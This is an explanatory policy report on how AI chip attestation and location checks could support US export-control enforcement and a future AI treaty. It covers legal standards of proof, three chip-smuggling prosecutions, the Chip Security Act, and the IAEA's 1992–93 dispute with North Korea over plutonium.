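# Evidence from AI chips: what export enforcement can act on and what a treaty needs to prove a violation

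## Chip evidence and the people it has to convince

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic for artificial intelligence, mostly huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Developers link thousands of chips to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. They then need more chips to run the model for users.

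Anyone can copy a data set or an algorithm, but copying an advanced chip takes a factory that very few companies have. This is the main reason governments count and track chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument. Three companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines TSMC uses. The most advanced developers train models on very large numbers of chips, for example more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would barely affect phones, cars or ordinary computers.

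Governments already track chips to enforce export controls. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces these controls, has restricted which advanced chips China can buy. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips still reaching China through university purchases and resale in Southeast Asia.

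Chip evidence could also support an agreement between states to limit AI, though this use is still hypothetical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, starts from the location of chips in its *Summary* of its work on this question, because states that promise restraint will want to know where the others keep their computing power.

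As of early December 2026, no states have accepted limits on AI that other states may check by inspecting their chips or data centres. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The passages from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain no duty to declare chips or admit inspectors. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Bessent also described an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the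 talks includes this understanding, so inspectors would have no text to check compliance against.

### What a chip report contains

A chip report relies mainly on two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of data. A fixed procedure turns any file into a string of set length, and changing one character in the file produces a completely different string. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash.

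A digital signature ties data to whoever holds a secret number called the signing key. The holder combines the key with a hash of the data, and anyone with the matching public number can check the result without being able to produce it. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how BlueField-3, a network processor, uses hashes and signatures. The processor's certificates contain one 384-bit hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable piece of firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device), and another of the firmware that runs afterwards. The device's measurements are then signed with a private key. A valid signature shows that somebody used the key, but it identifies the device only if nobody has copied the key out of it.

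Attestation is a digitally signed report from a chip on its identity and the software it runs. To check an Nvidia GPU, a checker first sends it a fresh random number. The chip hashes its firmware, puts the hashes and the random number in a report, and signs the report. The checker verifies the signature and confirms that the certificate behind it is Nvidia's and that Nvidia has not revoked it. The checker also confirms that the report contains the random number, which rules out a recording of an earlier report. Finally, the checker compares the hashes with the values Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware.

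Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of an attestation. They include the hardware model, a unique identifier, and the versions of the start-up firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer controls the GPU). They also show whether the hashes matched, whether the chip enforces secure boot, a feature that lets only approved software start, and whether anyone has left the debugging facilities open. No item records where the chip is or what it was computing. According to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum, under the title *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the signed measurements cover the firmware and the chip's fuses (tiny settings fixed in hardware), but attestation does not directly check the part of the driver that runs inside the computer's operating system. A successful attestation therefore establishes that a genuine GPU with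 genuine firmware replied just now. Other evidence is needed to show whether that GPU was used to train a forbidden model.

Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location without GPS by measuring the delay in its exchanges with the company's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which draws on a Reuters report. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the question was sent came from at most about 1,500 kilometres away. The true distance is usually a good deal shorter, because signals move more slowly in cables and take detours. A late reply proves very little, since network congestion also causes delay. The method therefore gives a rough upper limit on distance, which is often enough to tell one country from another.

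Nvidia offers these functions in Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers and that sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds (firms whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia says the program now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this figure does not measure how well the program works against smuggling. The same article notes that the cryptographic attestation covers only the two newest generations of chips, and that Nvidia has given neither a start date for the requirement nor the exact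 method for checking location.

A report from a chip is evidence of wrongdoing only when it can be compared with something else, usually a declaration. In a declaration, a state or company lists which chips it has, where they are and what it uses them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides treaty verification into two tasks for inspectors, checking that declared uses follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Chip reports help more with the first task, because a chip that nobody registered sends no report and the missing report raises no alarm.

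An audit trail is a time-ordered record of reports, checks and handling that lets someone who was not there reconstruct what happened. A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before finding a violation. Criminal courts generally require more certainty than civil courts, and states disagree about how much certainty to require of each other.

### One alert, two audiences

Suppose a company has declared that a GPU is at a certain data centre. A server sends the chip a challenge every morning, and one day the chip does not answer. The system raises an alert, an automatic sign that a chip is not where its owner declared, or not doing what its owner declared. Most of the possible causes are routine, such as a failed power supply, a changed firewall rule, or a return to the factory for repair. But the chip may also be being smuggled across a border.

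When a chip does not answer from its declared site, an export agency such as BIS first has to decide whether that deserves an investigator's time. Later, if the case gets that far, it has to convince a court in its own country. At the start, the missing answer is just a lead. The agency can ask the exporter for the paperwork, ask the customer for an explanation and send somebody to look. The customer usually wants to keep buying chips, so it has a reason to reply. If the explanation is a dead power supply, the agency has lost a few days. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends this order of work, with timing checks as a cheap first step and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Export-grade evidence is evidence good enough for one government to investigate, sanction or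 prosecute under its own law. The next section covers how much certainty American law requires at each step.

The situation is different when the same chip is in a data centre in a state that has signed a treaty, and an international body sends the challenge. The inspected state, or a company that answers to it, controls the building, the electricity, the network and the staff. If the chip doesn't respond, the state can say that the chip broke, that the inspecting body's own server failed, or that the chip's foreign maker disabled it remotely. Any of these might be true, so the inspecting body has to produce evidence that makes them hard to maintain.

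The evidence also has to convince third states, which are neither accuser nor accused but whose support a response may need. Most of them cannot test the record themselves, and they are likely to ask who built the chip and who ran the server before they ask what the server logged. Sceptics in the accusing country have to be convinced too. If the response is to impose sanctions or leave the treaty, legislators there will have to defend the consequences, and some will suspect that their own government wanted to find a violation. Internationally persuasive evidence is evidence that third states accept and that the accused state cannot easily dismiss as forged, mistaken or politically motivated.

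The same evidence can be more useful to an export investigator than to the parties to a treaty. Secret intelligence can be the best evidence an investigator has, but Baker and colleagues rate national intelligence work as harder for third parties to verify. The chipmaker's cooperation has a similar limit. BIS can rely on Nvidia's records and certificates, but a government that distrusts a chipmaker has reason to doubt the statements its chips sign. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of using chip features between states.

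A treaty body also has to worry when chip 4711 does respond. MIRI notes that the security of current chips was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the private key and using it to fake a location. A smuggler with a warehouse probably cannot do this, but a state with its own laboratories might. The declared site would then keep returning perfect reports while the chip was used somewhere else. MIRI expects domestic companies to be less adversarial and less willing to break laws than states, so it considers some of these tools more than a national regulator needs. Baker and colleagues say treaty verification should work even against states determined to conceal a violation.

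A rule against refusing to cooperate narrows the gap a little. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can define such a refusal as a procedural violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation it can count as a sign of a substantive one. Under a rule like that, the inspecting body could establish a violation without proving that someone took a chip across a border. It would need to prove that the chip did not respond, that the treaty required a response or a visit, and that the state allowed neither. Third states can judge these points more easily, although the proof still depends on a log they trust.

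### Export controls as a trial run

No AI treaty exists in which to try any of this, so researchers have looked elsewhere to practise. Avellar's IAPS report argues that export controls give governments a narrow setting in which to test methods that might later support international AI agreements, and that the work improves enforcement in the meantime. It defines verification as getting information that determines with high confidence whether somebody has violated export controls, and lists methods that policymakers could put to work in about a year: inspections, timing checks, closer screening of customers, and comparison of declared uses with a customer's known business. O'Gara and colleagues see a similar path for location reports, which could serve export controls now and, over time, agreements that restrict advanced hardware to responsible developers.

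A trial could settle the dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a proposed American tracking mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill behind the mandate, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, though never in writing, that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his claim from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Within weeks the company was requiring foreign neoclouds to use its own tracking software, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package. If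 BIS and Nvidia run the system for a few years and publish its failures, people will be able to judge feasibility from that record instead of from private remarks.

They would also learn how often the alarm is false, which may be the most useful number, and what it costs. The cost matters to BIS because, according to Avellar, the agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and even the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would not close the gap.

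Suppose an agency tracks 100,000 chips, smugglers have moved ten of them, and on any given day one in a thousand of the others fails to respond because of a fault. The agency would receive about 110 alerts a day, of which ten are real. For an export agency this is a decent list of leads, because a few questions to the customer will clear most of them. A treaty body that accused a state on each alert would make ten false accusations for every true one. Real figures from an export programme would show how long a chip must go without responding, or how many neighbouring chips must stop responding with it, before the ordinary explanations become unlikely.

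The rate of ordinary faults should carry over fairly well from export control to a treaty, since power supplies fail in much the same way under either, but the detection rate may not. In the example, the ten smuggled chips show up because smugglers cannot make them respond. A state that could forge the responses would produce no alerts at all, and a state that could not might switch off compliant chips at random to hide the missing ones. Avellar deliberately sets a lower bar, counting a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. That bar is sensible for smuggling, but in a treaty, one large evasion by a rich state may be exactly what the other parties fear. Baker and colleagues expect that such a state could get around chip-based checks until research has made substantial progress. They recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attacks on the proposed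 systems, so a trial that invited skilled attackers would be more informative for treaties than one that only monitored customers.

An export trial cannot show that a hostile state would accept the result. The companies under test want to keep their supplier. The software is Nvidia's, the data go to Nvidia's cloud, and the auditor is an American agency. China, whose access to chips the system is meant to restrict, has agreed to none of this. A treaty could also use very different equipment. One scheme outlined in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, would put purpose-built verification hardware into data centres and set up a further data centre, verified by both sides, to run the checks without exposing private data. An export agency has little reason to build either, so years of good results from Fleet Intelligence would leave both untried.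 Those years might even count against the software in a negotiation, since Beijing would know it as the tool Washington had used to keep chips out of China.

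## How an export case is built from a chip alert

Under American export law, officials can act on a chip alert long before anyone could prove a violation. BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes. These allow a range of measures, and harsher measures generally require stronger evidence. The table lists them in rough order, though officials can skip steps or take several at once.

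| Step | What officials must show | What one missing reply from a chip adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry after a report from an exporter, a rival or a tracking system | Nothing | Enough by itself |
| End-use check, a visit to the buyer's site | Nothing, but the host government has to agree | Enough by itself |
| Notice to a supplier that it needs a licence | An unacceptable risk that the goods will reach a forbidden user or use | A reason to look at the customer |
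| Temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from American goods for up to 180 days | That the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation | Little, without signs of concealment |
| Entry on the Entity List, whose members can buy controlled goods only under licence | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific and articulable facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests | One fact among several |
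| Seizure of goods | Probable cause to believe that someone is exporting them illegally | A reason to look for them |
| Civil penalty | A violation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not | Some support |
| Criminal conviction, after an indictment on probable cause | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including wilful intent | Almost nothing about intent |

Suppose the GPU that stopped responding in the earlier example belongs to a cloud company in Malaysia. BIS needs no legal ground to ask about it. The American exporter must keep its records of the sale for five years and hand them over on request, so an analyst can soon compare the order, the shipping papers and the address the buyer declared. Most inquiries would end there, because GPUs often stop responding when a power supply fails.

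The alert also affects the exporter's own liability, because many export prohibitions apply to a company that acts with "knowledge". The regulations define this as either positive knowledge that something is so or awareness of a high probability that it is so. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts it had or its wilful avoidance of facts. One missing reply does not make smuggling highly probable. But suppose that 200 of a customer's 250 GPUs stop responding within a month, and the customer gives no explanation and orders 500 more. A seller who fills that order without asking questions gives the government much of the evidence it needs to prove knowledge. An awkward side effect is that a company that collects location data faces more legal risk than one that never does.

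If the customer's explanation is poor, BIS can send an officer to check that the buyer exists and that the goods are at the location given in the paperwork. When this check takes place after delivery, officials call it a post-shipment verification. If BIS cannot confirm that a buyer is legitimate, it can put the company on its Unverified List, and suppliers then lose the licence exemptions for sales to it. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS starts this process once a foreign government has prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it starts moving the company to the Entity List. These steps do not rely on the chip's missing reply, which served only to prompt the visit.

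BIS can also write to a supplier such as Nvidia to say that any further sale to this customer needs a licence. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia such a letter, requiring a licence to sell A100 and H100 chips to China. The letter requires only a judgement about risk, and the customer may find out only when its orders stop arriving. A temporary denial order is harsher, and BIS usually issues it without hearing the company first. The order must be meant to prevent an "imminent" violation, which can mean one that is either soon or likely, and BIS can point to earlier violations that were deliberate or covert. The standard for adding a company to the Entity List is worded much like the test American courts apply when a police officer stops somebody on the street, which is well short of proof.

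For most civil violations, BIS does not have to show that the company knew about the violation. If BIS shows that the goods probably went to China without a licence, the company is liable for up to twice the value of the transaction or $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation), whichever is larger. At this stage defence lawyers will challenge the chip record itself, and if it is only a log of missing replies, they will question before an administrative law judge how often the system fails. BIS would have a much stronger case if one of the missing GPUs later answered a server in Hong Kong within two milliseconds. That reply could not have come from more than about 300 kilometres away, which excludes Malaysia, and no network fault can make a reply arrive too early.

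To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to convince a jury that a particular defendant knew the conduct was unlawful and went ahead anyway. No measurement of a chip can show that, so they need evidence about people.

### What carried three chip cases

Recent prosecutions show where this evidence comes from. The accounts below are based on charging documents, so they are allegations, and prosecutors can hold back evidence until trial.

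The largest case concerns servers from Supermicro, an American company that builds computers around Nvidia chips. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a firm in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. A logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth within about three weeks in the spring of 2025. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the three men's links to the company and noted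 that it is not a defendant.

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts the indictment's allegations that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Before a BIS inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moved them onto the replicas, while surveillance cameras filmed them.

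The prosecutors rely on this footage, the false end-user papers, payments through New York banks, and encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed quantities, destinations in China and ways to mislead inspectors. They cite no attestation, location check or missing reply, and they did not explain in their announcement what first drew their attention.

In a Texas case, agents intercepted the goods before they left the country. According to a BIS agent's sworn statement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, investigators received information around 10 May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse, destined for China. Two days later agents, one of them undercover, saw people there replacing Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", apparently a fake company. The export paperwork described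 the GPUs as "adapters" and "contactor controllers".

BIS detained the goods, and the intended recipient believed the undercover agent had stolen them. One alleged conspirator offered $1 million for their release if someone could inspect them first. Yuan allegedly helped find the inspectors, agreed that they should not mention China, and later directed discussions of a false story to tell BIS. An employee of his company cooperated with investigators. Shipping records and payments also tied the network to a buyer in Houston who had acquired at least $60 million of GPUs, partly with money from China. No chip report appears in the agent's summary of the evidence, though he swore he had left out part of what he knew.

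A third case, from Georgia, involved no smuggled chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes two attempts to buy servers in the names of Thai companies. In October 2023, defendant Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips, and signed a certificate that they were not going to China. He paid more than $20 million in advance. The seller noticed that an email about the compliance review was copied to someone with a company based in China and to nobody from the Thai buyer. The deal fell through when the chipmaker could not confirm the end user in Thailand, and a second deal for 500 servers also fell through.

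The prosecutors could still bring charges because conspiracy is a crime even when the plan fails. They have group chat messages in which English writes of certain company documents, "I fake these weeks ago", and another defendant, Stanley Yi Zheng, orders a colleague, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Zheng explained that mentioning China would draw the American government's attention to an embargo violation. These messages are close to ideal evidence of wilfulness.

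Of the three cases, a reporting system on the chips would have helped only in New York. The New Jersey GPUs were still in the United States, on pallets and without power, and the Georgia defendants never received any. The New York GPUs were replicas, which have no signing key. An inspector who picked twenty boxes at random, plugged in the servers and requested an attestation from each GPU would have discovered the fraud that afternoon. Unlike a sticker, which can be moved with a hair dryer, the identifier in a GPU's signed report is inside the chip.

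Remote checks would have worked less well. Avellar notes that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone uses them. Company-1 claimed to be storing its servers, so a missing reply would have been consistent with that. If every chip had to respond within, say, 60 days of delivery, long storage alone would have been suspicious. Even then, $510 million worth of servers could have reached China before the first alert.

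American agents have already used one kind of location report in chip cases, which comes from trackers they install themselves. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly placed tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a reprint of that report, adds that they track only selected shipments already under investigation, and that the trackers can help to build cases. This evidence suits a court well because the government chose the device and fitted it in secret, so the suspect had no opportunity to prepare a false signal. The trackers can also follow chips that nobody has plugged in.

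Insiders may be more valuable still, and Congress has considered paying them. A Senate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information leads to. Since fines can reach twice the value of a transaction, a warehouse worker who reported a dummy server might receive a large award. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to set up a secure platform for reports within 120 days and open an investigation within 60 days of a credible one. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully report violations. The Senate passed the bill and sent it to the House of Representatives.

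The government has also reduced what it will have to prove in future cases. The Texas conspirators allegedly named customers in places such as Thailand because shipments there needed no licence, so prosecutors had to show that the goods were really going to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain buyers with American ties. For most buyers there, an unlicensed shipment is now a violation wherever the chips end up. Licence applicants also tell BIS who will hold the chips and where, which it can compare with later chip reports.

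### Secret evidence and foreign help

A company can end up on the Entity List because of evidence that nobody outside the government sees. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote. The published notice usually gives the reasons in a few sentences. The committee needs specific facts but does not have to publish them, so it can rely on an intercepted call or a satellite photograph. The company can ask in writing for removal. It can also sue, but its chances are poor because Congress exempted these decisions from the statute under which courts normally review agency actions. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and arguments that BIS exceeded its powers.

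Criminal defendants have a much stronger right to know the evidence against them. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors ask a judge, in a closed hearing, for permission to replace a classified document with an unclassified summary or an admission of the facts it would prove. The judge can agree only if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If the judge refuses and the government still will not release the document, the judge can dismiss the charge.

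It is usually safer to use intelligence to decide where to look than to use it as evidence. An intercept might name a warehouse, and agents who then watch the warehouse can testify about what they saw. The Texas affidavit does not identify who supplied the information about the pallets, though it may well have been an ordinary informant. The court has little need to know, because an undercover agent saw the relabelling. All this depends on a judge whose orders bind both sides, and states in a dispute with each other usually have no such judge.

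BIS has far less power outside the United States. Its officers cannot arrest anyone in Malaysia or enter a data centre there without permission. Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the New York charges, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan. Several of the unnamed conspirators in the Texas affidavit appear to be in China. Zheng lives in Hong Kong but appeared before a judge in California after his arrest in March 2026.

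Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how slow such cases can be. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that American and Singaporean authorities had spent more than a year investigating it over suspected diversion of chips, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed and said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Dummy servers can pass a count, so BIS would presumably also want to know whether the people counting had switched the machines on.

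An export agency can make up for some of this by restricting trade. It can put a foreign company on a restricted-party list, or tell American suppliers to stop selling to it, without help from the government of the country where the company is based. But it often needs that government's help to get evidence for a jury, such as bank records, warehouse leases and witnesses.

### What location checks would add

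The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, assessed chip tracking as an enforcement tool in September 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It finds that physical inspection and timing checks run from "landmark" servers in known places are the most feasible. CSET prefers timing checks to inventory software, video inspections and schemes in which owners mail chips in for examination. Timing checks are also cheaper than site visits and easier to extend as the number of chips grows.

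CSET expects such a system to generate leads and make smuggling harder, and wants physical inspections to follow up those leads. This is consistent with the three prosecutions, where the proof came from people and documents. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that even an imperfect check would give BIS an early signal and help it choose better targets.

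CSET judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Advocates have quoted far smaller sums. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research by colleagues of the analyst Erich Grunewald suggesting that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. Both can be right, because the firmware is only one part of the system. Someone also has to run the landmark servers, collect the reports, track which chip belongs where, and visit the sites that trigger alerts. BIS is short of money and may find the travel hardest to pay for.

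CSET is also more doubtful than most supporters of tracking. It says the method has "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value and have received too little attention. To limit non-compliance, it recommends that one body know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and report any that are elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each owner reported only on its own chips, smugglers would be responsible for reporting their own smuggling. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would have such a conflict because it may lose a customer if it reports truthfully.

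Even a perfect location system would miss some evasion. As TecnoAndroid points out, a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any components, so a chip's location does not show who benefits from it. To establish that, investigators would need the cloud company's customer records.

CSET recommends letting companies try their preferred methods first, and then BIS could require the best ones or continue to let companies choose. Congress has been moving in a similar direction, but is much less strict about which methods count.

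### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Representative Foster cosponsors, would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that can track their location or monitor inventories. In early December 2026 the act was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

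Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose a "chip security mechanism" and accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one such mechanism. The department could choose this kind of monitoring instead of tracking, so the act could take full effect without any chip reporting its location. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, and that owners could move incriminating goods beforehand. The New York indictment supports the worry, since advance notice allegedly gave Sun and the other broker time to use the hair dryer. The department could still require surprise visits under its own rules.

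The bill would also change how BIS receives leads. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relayed a House committee's statement that chipmakers would have to share credible information about possible diversion. Much now depends on what companies choose to disclose. A duty to report would make it riskier for a seller to keep quiet after noticing a pattern of missing chips.

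Industry has objections to chip tracking beyond its being untested. Nvidia has campaigned with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", arguing in effect that a government able to find a chip might go on to demand the power to disable it. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety lobby group, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a geofence (a function that stops a chip working outside a set area). That answers the objection to this act, but it cannot bind a later Congress. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) calls the proposal not currently viable and more likely to do harm than good. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*, Huang and his allies also object to the export curbs themselves,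 which they say give the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei.

### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia expanded its tracking requirements without waiting for the act. Before 30 November 2026, its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, was voluntary except for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware reported that these companies had to enrol, but that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. The new requirement covers all neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to Huang and the board, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

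The requirement covers neoclouds but not universities, through which C4ADS also traced chips to China. It also does little for older chips. The New York indictment names B200, H100 and H200 GPUs, and the Texas complaint names A100s, H100s and H200s. Of these, only the B200 belongs to a generation for which Fleet Intelligence provides cryptographic attestation. For the others, BIS would have to rely on readings the chip has not signed.

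Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalty for a neocloud that refuses or stops reporting, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* observed. Nvidia could stop supplying the company, which would matter to a neocloud that needs next year's chips but not to a front company that plans to disappear after two large orders.

BIS can apply pressure that Nvidia can't, because the Export Administration Regulations prohibit false or misleading statements to the agency. A neocloud that gives BIS a forged location report in an audit commits a violation separate from any smuggling. The forgery may also be easier to prove, since investigators already have the false report.

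## Past accusations between states and why some were believed

A judge can decide whether a company lied to BIS, but a state that accuses another of breaking a treaty usually has no judge to go to and has to persuade other governments one at a time. Nobody has done this with evidence from AI chips, because no treaty limits them. Governments have made such accusations over plutonium, nerve agents and missiles, and five of those disputes left enough documents to compare. Useful points of comparison are what was measured, who held the evidence, whether anyone else could repeat the analysis, how the accused state replied, and whether other states believed the accusation and acted on it.

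### North Korea's plutonium, 1992 to 1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks such promises, account for its nuclear material. It did not send the agency a declaration until May 1992. Its central claim, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), was that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a crude bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods. It said it had done this in 1990, in a single run of a plant at its Yongbyon nuclear centre.

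Inspectors took their own samples of the plutonium and the radioactive waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria, and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States then analysed the samples.

One analysis dated the plutonium by how much americium-241 had built up in it. Separation removes nearly all americium, and plutonium-241 then decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. After *t* years there are roughly e^(0.0485*t*) − 1 americium atoms for every remaining plutonium-241 atom, or about 5 per hundred after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. The wipe samples indicated distinct separation runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

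Another analysis compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should have the same share, but these had different shares. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the two were "like two gloves which don't match", according to a statement the IAEA (1993) published. The mismatch suggested that there was other plutonium and waste somewhere.

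The laboratories could not determine how much plutonium was missing. Inspectors thought North Korea might have processed extra fuel from a small research reactor, which would yield a few tens of grams at most, or extra rods from its main reactor, which might yield several kilograms. North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the fuel had been irradiated. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove-box measurements. North Korea produced few operating records to support its explanations.

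The satellite pictures came after these results. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the plant, and their hosts told them it had one storey. American photographs from earlier years showed two storeys, with trenches running towards the plant, and later ones showed earth pushed up around the lower storey. At a second site, someone had covered what looked like a waste store with soil and planted trees on it. Blix explained that the waste mattered because a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while separating one kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

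North Korea refused access to both sites, saying they were military and objecting to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the pictures (*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). In February 1993 Blix's staff showed the pictures to the agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, in a closed session. The Board called for access without a vote.

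On 1 April the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance because it had refused the access its agreement required, which left the IAEA unable to verify that no material had gone into weapons. The Board did not find that North Korea had built a bomb or hidden plutonium.

Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, writes that the images were good enough to convince the Board. Governments were slow to act on this evidence. The Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, only to "invite" North Korea to comply. According to Albright, China and Japan opposed the United States when it sought sanctions in 1994. That October, the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the North Korean programme in return for reactors and fuel oil, and put off inspection of the two sites for at least five years.

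North Korea also destroyed much of the remaining evidence. When it emptied its main reactor in May and June 1994, the IAEA wanted to sample rods from known positions in the core to learn whether North Korea had replaced any earlier. North Korea offered samples from the storage pond instead. The agency declined because it would not know where in the core each rod had been.
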